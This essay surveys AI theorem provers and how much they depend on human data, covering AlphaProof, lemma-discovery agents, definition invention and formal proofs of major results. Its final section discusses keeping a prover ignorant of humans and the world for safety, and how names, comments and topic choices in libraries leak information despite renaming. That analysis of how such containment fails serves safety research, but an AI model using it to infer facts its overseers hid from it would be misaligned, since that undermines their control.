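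AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave AlphaProof's proofs full marks, which brought the total to 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Contestants get hours rather than days, so the medal comparison favors the machines. The result is still impressive because earlier systems had solved only a small fraction of the easiest IMO problems.

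### AlphaGo or AlphaZero?

After the 2024 announcement, people argued online about whether AlphaProof was closer to AlphaGo, which started from human games, or to AlphaZero, which started from the rules alone. Those who compared it to AlphaZero believed that only the problem statements came from people, like giving a Go program board positions without the moves to play. The other side pointed out that AlphaProof began as a pretrained language model, that a prover learns human tricks from human problems, and that Lean has many such tricks built in. Nobody in the discussion knew whether AlphaProof had also trained on human Lean proofs.

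According to the published method, AlphaProof imitated Mathlib's proofs before it practised and kept training on them afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fairly describes the system as the AlphaZero method applied to a pretrained language model, but AlphaGo is a better comparison because it also learned from human examples. AlphaGo used 30 million human positions, about 100 times as many examples as AlphaProof took from Mathlib. In one respect, though, AlphaProof is even further from AlphaZero than AlphaGo was, because it also drew on general text and practised on a library of human theorems.

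Some of AlphaProof's proofs show that it did move well beyond imitation. Its proof for a 2016 Putnam problem about an integral separately handles the case in which there are no real numbers. A mathematician would never write this, but the kernel accepts it, and it evidently did no harm during training.

AlphaZero gets relevant positions simply by playing from the empty board. If it had trained on boards with stones scattered at random, it would play ordinary Go much worse, because such positions almost never come up in a game. Mathematics has no similar starting point for generating relevant problem statements, and *alphaproof and the imo* gives this as the reason a prover's training "can't happen totally from scratch". Minimo is only a partial counterexample, because the problems it wrote mostly just got longer.

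### Formal proving in late 2026

Developers of open Lean provers have moved towards using more human text. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes how Kimina-Prover mixes reasoning in ordinary language with pieces of Lean code before it writes a proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also combines informal and formal reasoning. To do this, a model must first learn to reason in ordinary language, which in practice requires pretraining on text. The 2026 provers by Wang and colleagues and by Kripner and Straka were also pretrained on text.

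Companies now sell or develop such systems for wider use. The October 2025 milestones listed by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, include the release of Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, and a Lean proof, produced by prompting an AI, that settled a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Gauss, from the start-up Math, Inc., worked on Maryna Viazovska's proofs of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, Gauss helped to finish the Lean version for dimension 8 in five days. The version for dimension 24, with over 200,000 lines, took two weeks. Humans had already proved both results, and for dimension 8 mathematicians had also written a detailed plan of the formal version.

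General-purpose models have since produced bigger results. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A claim about the Riemann Hypothesis followed two months later. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that every point where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The function's behaviour is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed.

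On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines, but no proof that people could read. He said that he and Claude, Anthropic's general AI model, had proved the hypothesis, along with a generalised version for a family of related functions.

The next day Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a joint statement that said "We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had to establish that the library proves the Riemann Hypothesis, that it relies on no hidden extra assumption, and that no bug allowed a false step.

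- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis that was already in Mathlib.
- According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. This comes from a log that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published of his own checks.
- Several kernels written by different people accepted the proof. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one. The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof that contained no running code, so a malicious program in the source files could not interfere.

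Lean's developers had fixed two kernel bugs only four months earlier, so the number of independent checkers matters. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that all 175,187 files of the library compiled without errors. It also says that some repeat checks were still running on 22 November, including one in which Lean's standard kernel was checking the full exported proof. No finished check had found a problem.

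Mathematicians are taking longer to understand the proof than computers took to check it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof.

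Alpöge's account shows how much came from people. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result, in a field that resembles the arithmetic of whole numbers but is easier to work in. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations, and says Claude worked out how long the series had to be. He adds that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". The library also builds directly on Mathlib.

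This is the most striking formal proof, and all five human inputs went into it. Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing, a human expert chose the direction, and the idea came from a human proof. Public accounts don't describe how Claude learned to write Lean or how much it practised against a proof checker. The result therefore shows how far a model trained on human text can go with a proof checker, but it can't show whether the text was necessary.

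### Could developers drop the human data?

The argument that provers could do without human data starts with Go, where removing the human games made the program both simpler and stronger. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero and also worked on AlphaProof, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue more generally that AI systems are approaching the limit of what they can learn from human data in fields such as mathematics. They expect further progress to come mainly from agents' own experience. AlphaProof learns this way after its first two stages. But their argument is about the source of further progress, and a system that improves through experience can still need human data to start.

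AlphaGeometry2 provides more direct evidence, because its pretrained and randomly initialised models ended up equally good. Human proofs may also limit a prover. People write them to be readable and as general as possible, but neither quality helps a search that only has to find proofs that the kernel accepts.

The argument against training without human text is that a random network writing Lean, unlike two random Go players, produces nothing it can learn from. Developers who remove the human text usually have to replace it with some other human design. DeepHOL had a fixed menu of tactics and a statistic for finding relevant theorems, and Minimo had a grammar and a list of possible steps. Outside mathematics, DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. It received a reward for each of 12 milestones along the way, but nobody knows how to list such milestones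 for a deep theorem.

The experiments so far cover only some of the possibilities:

| What developers withheld | Has anybody tried it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General text, in geometry | Yes, at scale | No loss for a single model |
| Human proofs, with a fixed menu of tactics | Yes, with DeepHOL in 2019 | 56.3% of theorems, compared with 59.9% when it also had human proofs |
| Problem statements, proofs and text | Yes, but only in small experiments | Some learning, then mostly longer statements or no further progress |
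| General text, for a prover that writes its own Lean tactics | Apparently not at scale | Unknown |
| All human mathematics beyond the axioms, on olympiad problems | Apparently not | Unknown |

The third row is the closest to a failure, but those systems were tiny by current standards. Still, they ran into obstacles that more computing power might not remove. The lower two rows are gaps in the evidence. The Evariste and NanoProof teams thought that a prover had to learn tactics from existing proofs first, but neither reported a large run that tested this.

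It would be informative to train a randomly initialised network on AlphaProof's 80 million formal statements. The translator would still need human text, but the prover would never see that text. The network would need another way to learn its first tactics, perhaps from Mathlib's proofs or from short proofs that a program generates at random. The run might take as much compute as AlphaProof's main phase, 80,000 TPU-days, which Hubert and colleagues say is probably beyond most academic groups. The companies that could afford it want the strongest prover they can get and can easily obtain human text, so they have little reason to train a version that would probably be weaker.

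Two people in an online discussion considered a harder test, in which a system must solve more than 95% of IMO problems from the axioms of set theory without ever having seen human problems, proofs or libraries. Both said they would be astonished if any system succeeded. They were less sure whether such a system could manage the much easier goal of proving Cantor's theorem, that every set has more subsets than elements. The usual proof is only a few lines long, but it depends on thinking of one unusual set.

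## Can a prover invent the definitions and lemmas it needs?

A prover that starts from the axioms has no library like Mathlib to draw on, so it has to invent the definitions and lemmas (theorems proved mainly for use in other proofs) it needs. These add no new truths, because anyone can replace a lemma with its proof and a defined term with its definition. But without them, a proof can become too long to find or even to write down.

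Suppose a prover knows that a property P holds for 0, and that for every x, P(x) implies P(x + 1). It has to prove P(2ⁿ) without induction, which would settle the matter for all numbers at once. The direct route goes from P(0) to P(1), then to P(2), and for n = 20 it takes 1,048,576 steps. The prover can do much better by storing lemmas of the form "for every x, P(x) implies P(x + 2ᵏ)":

```
Given:     P(x) implies P(x + 1)
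Lemma 1:   P(x) implies P(x + 2)            use the given fact twice
Lemma 2:   P(x) implies P(x + 4)            use lemma 1 twice
Lemma 3:   P(x) implies P(x + 8)            use lemma 2 twice
...
Lemma 20:  P(x) implies P(x + 1,048,576)    use lemma 19 twice
```

One more step then takes the prover from P(0) to P(1,048,576), so the whole proof has 41 steps. If we replace lemma 20 with its proof, we get two copies of lemma 19. Replacing those gives four copies of lemma 18, and repeating this down to the given fact gives 1,048,576 copies of it. The lemmas shorten the proof so much because they hold for every x. If the prover had stored only "P(0) implies P(2)", it couldn't use that to get from P(2) to P(4).

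Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that any first-order proof with lemmas can be converted into one without them. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems whose proofs grow slowly if lemmas are allowed, but whose shortest proofs without lemmas grow like the sequence 2, 4, 16, 65,536, in which each number is 2 raised to the power of the previous one. The next number in the sequence has nearly 20,000 digits. For propositional logic, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) lists as an open problem whether definitions that abbreviate long formulas can shorten proofs by more than a polynomial amount, for example from 2ⁿ steps to n rather than from n³ to n.

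Human mathematics depends heavily on this kind of saving. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) replaced every reference in Mathlib's entries with what it stands for until only basic terms remained. One result in algebraic geometry expanded to about 10¹⁰⁴ terms, too many for any search to find one term at a time. Each extra layer of definitions and lemmas roughly doubled the expanded length, as in the example above, while the entries as written stayed about the same length.

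### A library that starts from three axioms

Ota and colleagues also let their stack-based agent keep some of the theorems it finds. The agent starts with the same four actions as before (three axioms and modus ponens) and takes at most seven steps per attempt. It runs for six generations of 204,800 attempts each. After each generation, a program selects some of the theorems the agent has reached and makes each a new action that puts the theorem on the stack as if it were an axiom. A new network then starts training with the longer list of actions.

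The program first discards theorems that are special cases of others. For example, it drops (A → B) → (A → B) if it has A → A, because putting A → B in place of A gives the longer formula. It then ranks the rest by how reliably the current network can prove them again:

```
estimated success rate = (times proved + 1) / (times attempted + 2)
```

Theorems with the lowest success rates come first, since a lemma the agent can easily prove again saves little work. A theorem it proved in 9 of 10 attempts scores 0.83. One it failed to prove in all 3 attempts scores 0.2, and one it failed to prove in all 18 scores 0.05, so a few unlucky failures don't put a theorem at the top of the list. Ota and colleagues added 20 theorems after the first generation, then 10, 5, 2 and 1, and none after the last, for a total of 38.

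Two of these were:

```
Thm1:  ¬A → (A → B)
Thm2:  (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))
```

Thm1 is the familiar rule that a contradiction implies anything. Thm2 is the second axiom with an irrelevant condition D inserted, and few people would think of storing it. But together they give a short proof of A → (¬A → B), a theorem that GPT-5 failed to prove at its high reasoning setting until Ota and colleagues gave it the agent's lemmas. Here is one proof that uses both, with the letters already filled in, as in the earlier proof of A → A.

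| Step | Action | New formula on top of the stack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ax1 | A → (¬A → A) |
| 2 | Thm1 | ¬A → (A → B) |
| 3 | Thm2 | (¬A → (A → B)) → (A → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B))) |
| 4 | Modus ponens | A → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B)) |
| 5 | Ax2 | (A → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B))) → ((A → (¬A → A)) → (A → (¬A → B))) |
| 6 | Modus ponens | (A → (¬A → A)) → (A → (¬A → B)) |
| 7 | Modus ponens | A → (¬A → B) |

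A direct proof from the axioms takes 15 actions, which is more than an attempt allows. But each of the two lemmas has a proof of seven actions, so the agent can find them in one generation and prove theorems like this one in the next.

Over the six generations, the agent found tens of thousands of theorems. Ota and colleagues compared these with the 30 problems from Kleene's logic textbook that Poesia and colleagues had used to test Minimo. The agent never saw these problems in training, but its theorems included nine of them. GPT-5 at high effort proved seven.

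The gap is only two problems, and the conditions were very different. The agent made over a million attempts and got credit for any textbook theorem it happened to reach, whereas GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem. Ota and colleagues included the comparison to show that the problems are hard in this system, where even short theorems can have awkward proofs. They don't claim that their method beats language models in general.

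The lemmas also helped systems that had no part in finding them, which is a better sign that they are useful. When Ota and colleagues listed the lemmas in the prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both proved more of the problems, and GPT-5 did so at every level of reasoning effort.

### The cost of a longer menu

Each stored lemma adds a choice at every step. With four actions and seven steps, there are at most 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences, so the agent's 204,800 attempts in the first generation were enough to try every one without any learning. With 42 actions, there are 42⁷, or about 230 billion. Most of these can't end in a finished proof, since the agent needs exactly four formulas and three uses of modus ponens in a workable order. That leaves about 14 million possibilities, compared with 405 in the first generation. The last generation's attempts could cover at most about 1.5% of them.

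For the theorem in the table, we can work out what this means for a search that picks actions blindly:

| Actions available | Length of proof | Sequences of that length |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms and modus ponens | 15 | About 1.1 billion |
| The same, with Thm1 and Thm2 | 7 | About 280,000 |
| The same, with all 38 lemmas | 7 | About 230 billion |

The two right lemmas make the search almost 4,000 times smaller, but the full library makes it over 200 times larger than with no lemmas. A trained network can learn to ignore most of the library, so the agent's search doesn't grow by that much. But the network still has to learn which lemmas matter for which goals, as DeepHOL did with its 10,000 premises.

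Barkeshli and colleagues describe the same trade-off with a formula. If a search has b choices at each step and the proof is D steps long, a blind search takes about bᴰ tries. Adding a lemma reduces D but increases b. Going from 4 actions to 42 helps a blind search only if the proofs shrink to less than about 37% of their original length.

Ota and colleagues tested only propositional logic, with a single set of axioms. This is an easy place to start, because a truth table can settle whether any formula is a theorem. They leave richer systems, such as first-order logic and set theory, to future work. Their experiment is one of the smallest of its kind, but also one of the cleanest, because the agent had only one of the five human inputs, the logical rules.

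### Learning methods from solved equations

A prover can store methods as well as theorems. In *Peano*, Poesia and Goodman (2022) tried this with school algebra, using the proof environment of the same name that Minimo later adopted. They turned exercises from five sections of Khan Academy's online course into templates that produce random problems. The exercises range from evaluating expressions to solving equations such as 3x − 1 = 2.

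An agent trained by an existing reinforcement learning method learned to solve everything in the first two sections, whose solutions take up to six steps, but then stalled. Equations such as x + 5 = 8 take up to nine steps, and an agent choosing steps at random would find the shortest solution to x + 1 = 2 about once in a trillion attempts. Students don't have this difficulty because they already know how to simplify an expression by the time they reach equations. They subtract 5 from both sides, simplify the left side, and simplify the right side, which takes three steps instead of nine.

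Poesia and Goodman therefore let the agent build its own tactics. A program takes pairs of segments from the agent's solutions. If both segments apply the same actions in the same order, it keeps what they share and replaces the rest with parameters. One resulting tactic uses the fact that adding 0 changes nothing, then rewrites the expression accordingly. The program scores each candidate by this formula:

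```
utility = m × (n − 1) / p
```

A candidate tactic's score is m(n − 1)/p, where m is the number of segments in past solutions that it could replace, n is the number of actions it combines, and p is its number of parameters. Each replacement saves n − 1 actions. A tactic that combines three actions, has two parameters and fits 40 segments scores 40 × 2 / 2 = 40. One that combines two actions, has one parameter and fits 50 segments scores 50. Candidates that score above a threshold become new actions, and the program rewrites the old solutions to use them before the next round of training, so later tactics can contain earlier ones.

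With this addition, the agent learned to solve all five sections. Once it had 18 tactics, it could solve a one-step addition equation in three actions, a solution that random choices would produce about once in 780,000 attempts. The tactics made the list of actions longer, but they saved much more search than they added. A Peano tactic also adds only its final result to the proof, without the steps in between, which limits the number of options at the next step.

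Poesia and Goodman also sorted the problems by the dependencies among the tactics. The resulting order largely matched Khan Academy's, although the agent had seen the problems in random order. A second agent that followed the recovered order learned significantly faster.

This agent had more human help than Ota's. Poesia and Goodman wrote the axioms specifically for these problems, phrased some of them to apply only where they were likely to be useful, and built in a calculator for the arithmetic. The course also supplied problems at every level, so the agent learned the tactics it needed for the hard sections from the easy ones. A prover that sets its own problems would have to produce the easier ones itself.

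### Which theorems deserve a name?

Ota's program keeps what is general and hard to prove again, and Poesia and Goodman's keeps what would have shortened past solutions. Kasriel, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, propose measuring a theorem by how often later proofs reuse it and how much it raises the probability that the prover finds those proofs. For example, if a prover gives a proof a probability of 1% on its own and 5% when it can use a certain lemma, the lemma is useful for that proof. The team built these measures into Minimo's loop of conjecturing and proving and trained a model from scratch. According to Ota and colleagues, Kasriel and Lu's team also had a language model judge whether the resulting theorems looked useful. This is weaker evidence than Ota's test, in which the lemmas had to help prove something.

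All of these measures reward a kind of compression, which some researchers think distinguishes the mathematics people care about from the rest. Decimal notation is a simple example. If the only symbol is 1, writing the number n as a sum takes n symbols. If we also have symbols for 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000, we can write 999,999 with nine copies of each of the six symbols, or 54 in total. Each new symbol multiplies the range of numbers we can reach by ten.

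Aksenov and colleagues prove that this works for sums, where order doesn't matter, but fails for arbitrary strings of symbols, where it does. Even with a library of abbreviations that grows polynomially with the length of the strings, the hardest strings get shorter only by a constant factor, because most strings have no repeated structure. Order also matters in formal proofs, but the growth they measured in Mathlib looks like the growth for sums. They conclude that human mathematics is a thin, highly compressible part of what can be deduced, and that AI systems should explore where compression is possible.

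This is an appealing guide for a system that has never seen human mathematics, because it can measure compression without asking anybody. Barkeshli and colleagues give two versions of the idea. One scores a theorem by the length of its shortest proof divided by the length of its statement, so a short statement with a long proof scores highly. The other, which they take from work on computer programs, scores any new abbreviation by what it saves:

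```
utility = cost of the library − cost of the abbreviation − cost of the library rewritten with it
```

Suppose a library has 10,000 symbols, and a pattern of 20 symbols appears in it 30 times. Storing the pattern takes 20 symbols. Replacing each occurrence with a two-symbol name shrinks the library to 9,460 symbols, so the utility is 10,000 − 20 − 9,460 = 520. If the pattern appears only once, the utility is −2, so the pattern isn't worth storing.

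A theorem's score depends on which definitions and lemmas the system already has. The statement that 4,817 × 9,236 = 44,489,812 scores very highly if it has to be proved by counting in ones, and poorly once the system has decimal notation and long multiplication. This is the right behavior, but it means that a prover with a poor library will also be poor at picking out valuable theorems.

A more serious weakness of the Mathlib evidence is that people wrote Mathlib and chose its definitions to keep the entries short. The measurements therefore show that human mathematicians compress, but not that a system compressing its own results will arrive at anything like human mathematics. If a conjecturer drifts into a dull area, as Minimo did with its longer and longer formulas about the identity element, a compression score may just lead it to organize dull theorems more compactly.

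Barkeshli and colleagues hope that the structure of provable statements will by itself single out the interesting ones. But they also consider that people's choice of concepts may reflect evolution and life in the physical world. In that case, they write, AI systems "must first understand us" to discover mathematics. A prover that developers kept ignorant of people could then still prove what it was asked to, but it would lack the knowledge it needed to decide for itself which concepts are worth having.

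They also suggest a way around the problem. Developers could choose a large, simple class of tasks, such as random Diophantine equations (polynomial equations to solve in whole numbers), and reward a system for solving more of them. A lemma or definition would then be good if it helped the system do this. Developers would still have to choose the class, but the system wouldn't need any text or human proofs, and the supply of problems would be unlimited.

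### New definitions

Inventing definitions is harder than collecting lemmas. A prover finds possible lemmas whenever it searches, since every step it completes proves something. A definition isn't true or false, so searching for proofs won't produce one. The language of Ota's agent, for example, has only "implies" and a symbol ⊥ for falsity, so "A and B" is (A → (B → ⊥)) → ⊥. The agent can store theorems about such formulas, but it never introduces a symbol for "and".

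*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces Fermat, an environment where the available actions include defining a new concept, proposing a conjecture and trying to prove one. A conventional solver handles the proofs. The hard part is choosing which of the many possible concepts to pursue, so Fermat uses a program that scores how interesting each one is. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model propose versions of this program and kept improving the better ones. The evolved programs were notably better than hand-written ones at discovering concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields.

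This doesn't settle whether a system without general knowledge could do the same, because the language model that writes the scoring programs was trained on general text. Barkeshli and colleagues add that the environment's rewards depend on reproducing a given set of goals. People therefore still decide what counts as a good discovery, although the finished scoring program is only code and need not contain knowledge of the outside world.

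Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing without text in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, which tested whether a system could rediscover the Euler characteristic. This is the number of vertices of a solid minus its edges plus its faces, so for a cube it is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1758 that it is 2 for every polyhedron, but it is 0 for a solid with a hole through it, such as a picture frame. Mathematicians took more than a century to explain this properly, using ideas known as homology.

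The explanation starts by dividing a surface into triangles and recording how they fit together in two matrices. One shows which vertices each edge joins, and the other shows which edges border each triangle. Let r₁ and r₂ be the ranks of the two matrices (the number of independent columns in each). Then three new quantities, the Betti numbers, are:

```
b₀ = V − r₁           the number of separate pieces
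b₁ = E − r₁ − r₂      twice the number of holes, for an ordinary closed surface
b₂ = F − r₂           the number of pieces that enclose a space

b₀ − b₁ + b₂ = V − E + F
```

The ranks cancel in the last line. For a triangular pyramid, V = 4, E = 6 and F = 4, both ranks are 3, and the Betti numbers are 1, 0 and 1. A ring-shaped surface made of 7 vertices, 21 edges and 14 triangles has ranks 6 and 13, Betti numbers 1, 2 and 1, and Euler characteristic 0.

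Aggarwal and colleagues gave their system the sizes, ranks and nullities of such matrices for many surfaces. (Nullity is the number of columns minus the rank.) A conjecturing agent fits formulas to this data and combines them into statements. A sceptical agent sets how much weight the conjecturer gives each surface, so it can bring in rings after the conjecturer finds a rule that holds only for spheres. A prover then tests each statement. The conjecturer earns its largest reward when a statement passes, and the sceptic receives an equal penalty.

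To see which parts mattered, Aggarwal and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | Share of statements using V − E + F | Share using b₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting alone | 0% | 0% |
| Full system | 2.47% | 5.67% |
| No reward for provable statements | 2.44% | 3.24% |
| No sceptical agent | 2.39% | 4.63% |

In this experiment, which ran on a laptop, only the full system achieved the goal, a statement relating the two definitions of the Euler characteristic. Feedback from the prover barely changed how often the system used V − E + F, but it nearly doubled the use of b₁. This fits the history, in which people noticed the first pattern by counting and needed attempts at proof to arrive at the second.

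The achievement is smaller than "rediscovering homology" suggests. People supplied the main insight, which was to represent a surface by these two matrices and study their ranks. With nullities and ranks among the ingredients, b₁ is a single subtraction. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to control for. Most of what the system wrote contained neither concept, and the researchers picked out the interesting statements because they already knew what to look for. The results do show that a need for provable statements can push a search towards a good concept without a language model. In some runs, a prewritten Lean proof did the checking.

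### Olympiad problems from bare set theory

Barkeshli and colleagues propose an acid test for automated discovery in which a system runs in a loop, adds what it finds to its knowledge, and must keep making new and interesting discoveries. They know of no system that has passed. This test needs somebody to judge which discoveries are interesting. The test from the online discussion mentioned earlier, in which a system must solve over 95% of IMO problems in ZFC without having seen any human mathematics, needs no such judge because people have already chosen the problems.

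Under the proposer's conditions, the system may not train on any human text, or on computer-generated material that relies on human mathematical ideas beyond ZFC. It may use a procedure like AlphaGeometry's to generate synthetic theorems if the deduction engine contains very little human mathematics. It must also solve combinatorics problems, which were hardest for AlphaProof. The proposer thought success on a version that allows training on ordinary text with no mathematics in it would be nearly as astonishing.

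The other participant thought that passing the test would probably show that the system could come up with interesting mathematical concepts. They argued that AI systems are good at the "algebraic" parts of mathematics, which involve manipulating fixed concepts, but much worse at forming concepts to make sense of their material and then building further concepts on those. They were far less sure what a pass mark of 25% instead of 95% would show, because some olympiad problems may need few new concepts. The proposer guessed that more than a fifth of the forum's members who expected human-level AI within two or three years would have thought the full test achievable in 2025 if a leading company had tried.

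No published system is near 95% under these conditions. AlphaProof fell well short of that even with all five human inputs and far more computing power than any of the systems in this section, and AlphaGeometry relied on an engine with many human-made rules. Ota's agent does meet the conditions, but it proved only nine textbook theorems about "implies" and "not".

Bare ZFC also makes the problems harder to state. The axioms mention only sets and membership, so a number has to be a set too. In the usual construction, 0 is the empty set and every other number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}. Written out in full, each number is about twice as long as the one before, and the number 20 contains 524,288 copies of ∅. A shorter description needs definitions. If the test's designers include them in the problems, they give the system part of what it was supposed to invent.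 Otherwise, the system has to discover numbers, functions and so on before it can make progress on an olympiad problem.

The easier version that the two considered, proving Cantor's theorem in ZFC, needs far fewer concepts. Suppose a function f assigns a subset of A to every element of A. Let D be the set of all x in A that don't belong to f(x). If D were f(d) for some d, then d would belong to D exactly when it didn't, so f misses D, and A has more subsets than elements. The condition that defines D, "x is not in f(x)", is one of the shortest that the available symbols allow, so a system that tried short conditions systematically should find it early. Cantor's theorem therefore seems a sensible next goal for a method like Ota's, once someone has extended it beyond propositional logic.

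## What do formal training environments reveal about people and the world?

A prover that starts with a few axioms, like the agent built by Ota and colleagues, receives almost nothing else from people. Stronger provers also receive libraries, problems and text, which contain traces of the people who wrote them. Developers who want to keep a prover ignorant of the world for safety therefore have to worry about leakage, which is information about people or the physical world that reaches the prover through a supposedly formal environment.

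One strict standard, proposed in online discussions of AI safety, is to train an AI only on inputs that would be just as likely in another universe, where atoms obeyed different laws and octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds built the AI. An input that meets this standard exactly can't help any system, however intelligent, work out which of the two universes it is in, because the input is no better evidence for one than for the other.

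Logical rules reveal little about people. Octopuses would presumably also find that "p and q" follows from p and q. They might prefer different axioms for set theory, so the human choice of axioms contains a little information, but it is hard to see what a prover could learn about people from it. The other four human inputs contain much more information.

### Names, comments and author lines

Mathlib now has more than 400,000 theorems and definitions in about 10,000 files, according to *Lean Finder V2* (2026). A file normally begins with a copyright notice that gives the year and the authors' names. Theorem names are made of abbreviated English. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that tidies Lean code to Mathlib's standards. The instructions require a comment on every public theorem and definition, and names that describe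 the conclusion, such as `add_comm` for the theorem that a + b = b + a. If a quarter of Mathlib's entries had a 20-word comment, the comments would total two million words of English, about as much as twenty novels.

Some theorem names also contain people's names. One exercise in *Beyond Compilation* (2026) is named `jirilebl_ca_ca_17658`, apparently after Jiří Lebl, a mathematician who wrote a free textbook on complex analysis.

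Even without knowing what an author is, a network trained only on Mathlib could learn that the same names recur at the top of many files, that each tends to go with certain topics, and that some often appear together. A capable learner might infer that the library has many makers who specialise and cooperate, and that they have worked on it for years. It would also learn some English from the comments, which would make any other text it came across more informative.

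Developers can easily remove all of this with a program that deletes the comments and notices and replaces every name with a meaningless string, and the kernel will still accept the proofs. *An Ensemble Approach for Automated Theorem Proving* (2023) explains that a prover can in principle manage without names, at least in first-order logic, because the axioms and the conjecture fully specify what each name means.

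Several experiments suggest that hiding names weakens a prover only slightly. In *ENIGMA Anonymous*, Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2020) hid all names from the learned part of E, the conventional prover that Aygün and colleagues used for comparison. One version replaced each function's name with its number of inputs, so that + and × both became "f2". With ten seconds per problem, E solved 14,966 of 57,880 problems from the Mizar library. After three rounds of learning from its own proofs, the version with hidden names solved 24,347, which is comparable to the best methods that used names. The system had practised on these problems, but so had the methods that used names.

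The graph network in *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* also works without names, identifying each symbol only by its connections to the formulas that contain it. Guided by this network, leanCoP proved 1,322 of the 3,252 unseen Mizar problems after one round of training, while rlCoP proved 908 with the same amount of search. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of names, because the two systems also learned in different ways, but the lack of names evidently didn't prevent a large improvement.

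Names may matter more to a prover that has to search a large library. *Passport* (2022) describes a Coq prover that uses identifiers, including the names of definitions, which an earlier prover, TacTok, had erased. Its designers evidently thought the identifiers held useful information. For example, a prover that can read the name `add_comm` has a clue to what that theorem is about.

Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested how much pretrained models depend on such shortcuts. Li scrambled the names of every definition, operator, axiom and theorem in 68 theorems from the Natural Number Game, in steps from the original names to completely random strings. Five models attempted every theorem five times at each level of scrambling. All five became significantly slower. Two general models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also proved significantly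 fewer theorems. Three models that reason at length before they answer (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2) showed no statistically significant loss, although a test with only 68 theorems could easily have missed a small one.

Partly scrambled names sometimes hurt the models' performance more than completely random ones. Li suspects that the remaining clues distracted the models. A developer who only partly cleans a library might therefore weaken the prover somewhat and still leak information.

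These models had learned a great deal from human text, so the test doesn't show how a prover trained from scratch would do. Li also notes that the scrambled game still has the structure of ordinary arithmetic, which a model might recognise. No model's output mentioned recognising it, but the same problem affects any attempt to hide information by renaming.

### What renaming leaves behind

*Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* includes a direct test of how much structure alone reveals. The researchers trained a network to guess hidden symbol names from the surrounding formulas. On unseen problems, it guessed about 65% of the symbols correctly, and for 544 of the 3,252 test conjectures, it correctly named every symbol in the conjecture.

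Many of its mistakes were sensible too. It confused 0 with 1, real numbers with natural numbers, and "reflexive" with "transitive". In one theorem about sets, it gave a probability of about 0.75 to the correct placement of intersection and union, and about 0.2 to the version with the two swapped, which is also a true theorem.

The network could do this only because the researchers had given it the correct names during training. A network that had never seen the word "Abelian" could learn what the property means, but it couldn't work out the word or that it honours the mathematician Niels Henrik Abel. Renaming therefore removes facts about people but leaves the concepts. If somebody later gave the prover an ordinary library, it could probably match many of its nameless concepts to human words quickly.

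Renaming also can't hide which theorems people chose to formalise. Mathlib includes the rule that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its decimal digits is. The digits of 471 sum to 12, for example, and 3 divides both numbers. The same rule works in base 4, 7 or 13, and there is no mathematical reason to single out base 10. Makers with eight fingers might have included a rule for base 8, where the digit sum tests for divisibility by 7. A library that treats 10 as special is therefore evidence about its makers, though picking one base from 2 to 20 takes only about four bits of information. A prover couldn't infer from this alone that people have ten fingers, but it might combine this clue with others.

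Some topics are more informative. Tensor networks, the subject of the autoformalisation project mentioned above, are a tool physicists use to describe many-particle quantum systems. A prover trained on a library full of such mathematics would not learn which particles exist, but it would get a strong hint about which structures its makers needed. Mathlib also defines Turing machines, an idealised model of a computer, so a prover that uses it doesn't have to invent the idea that a machine could be carrying out the prover's calculations.

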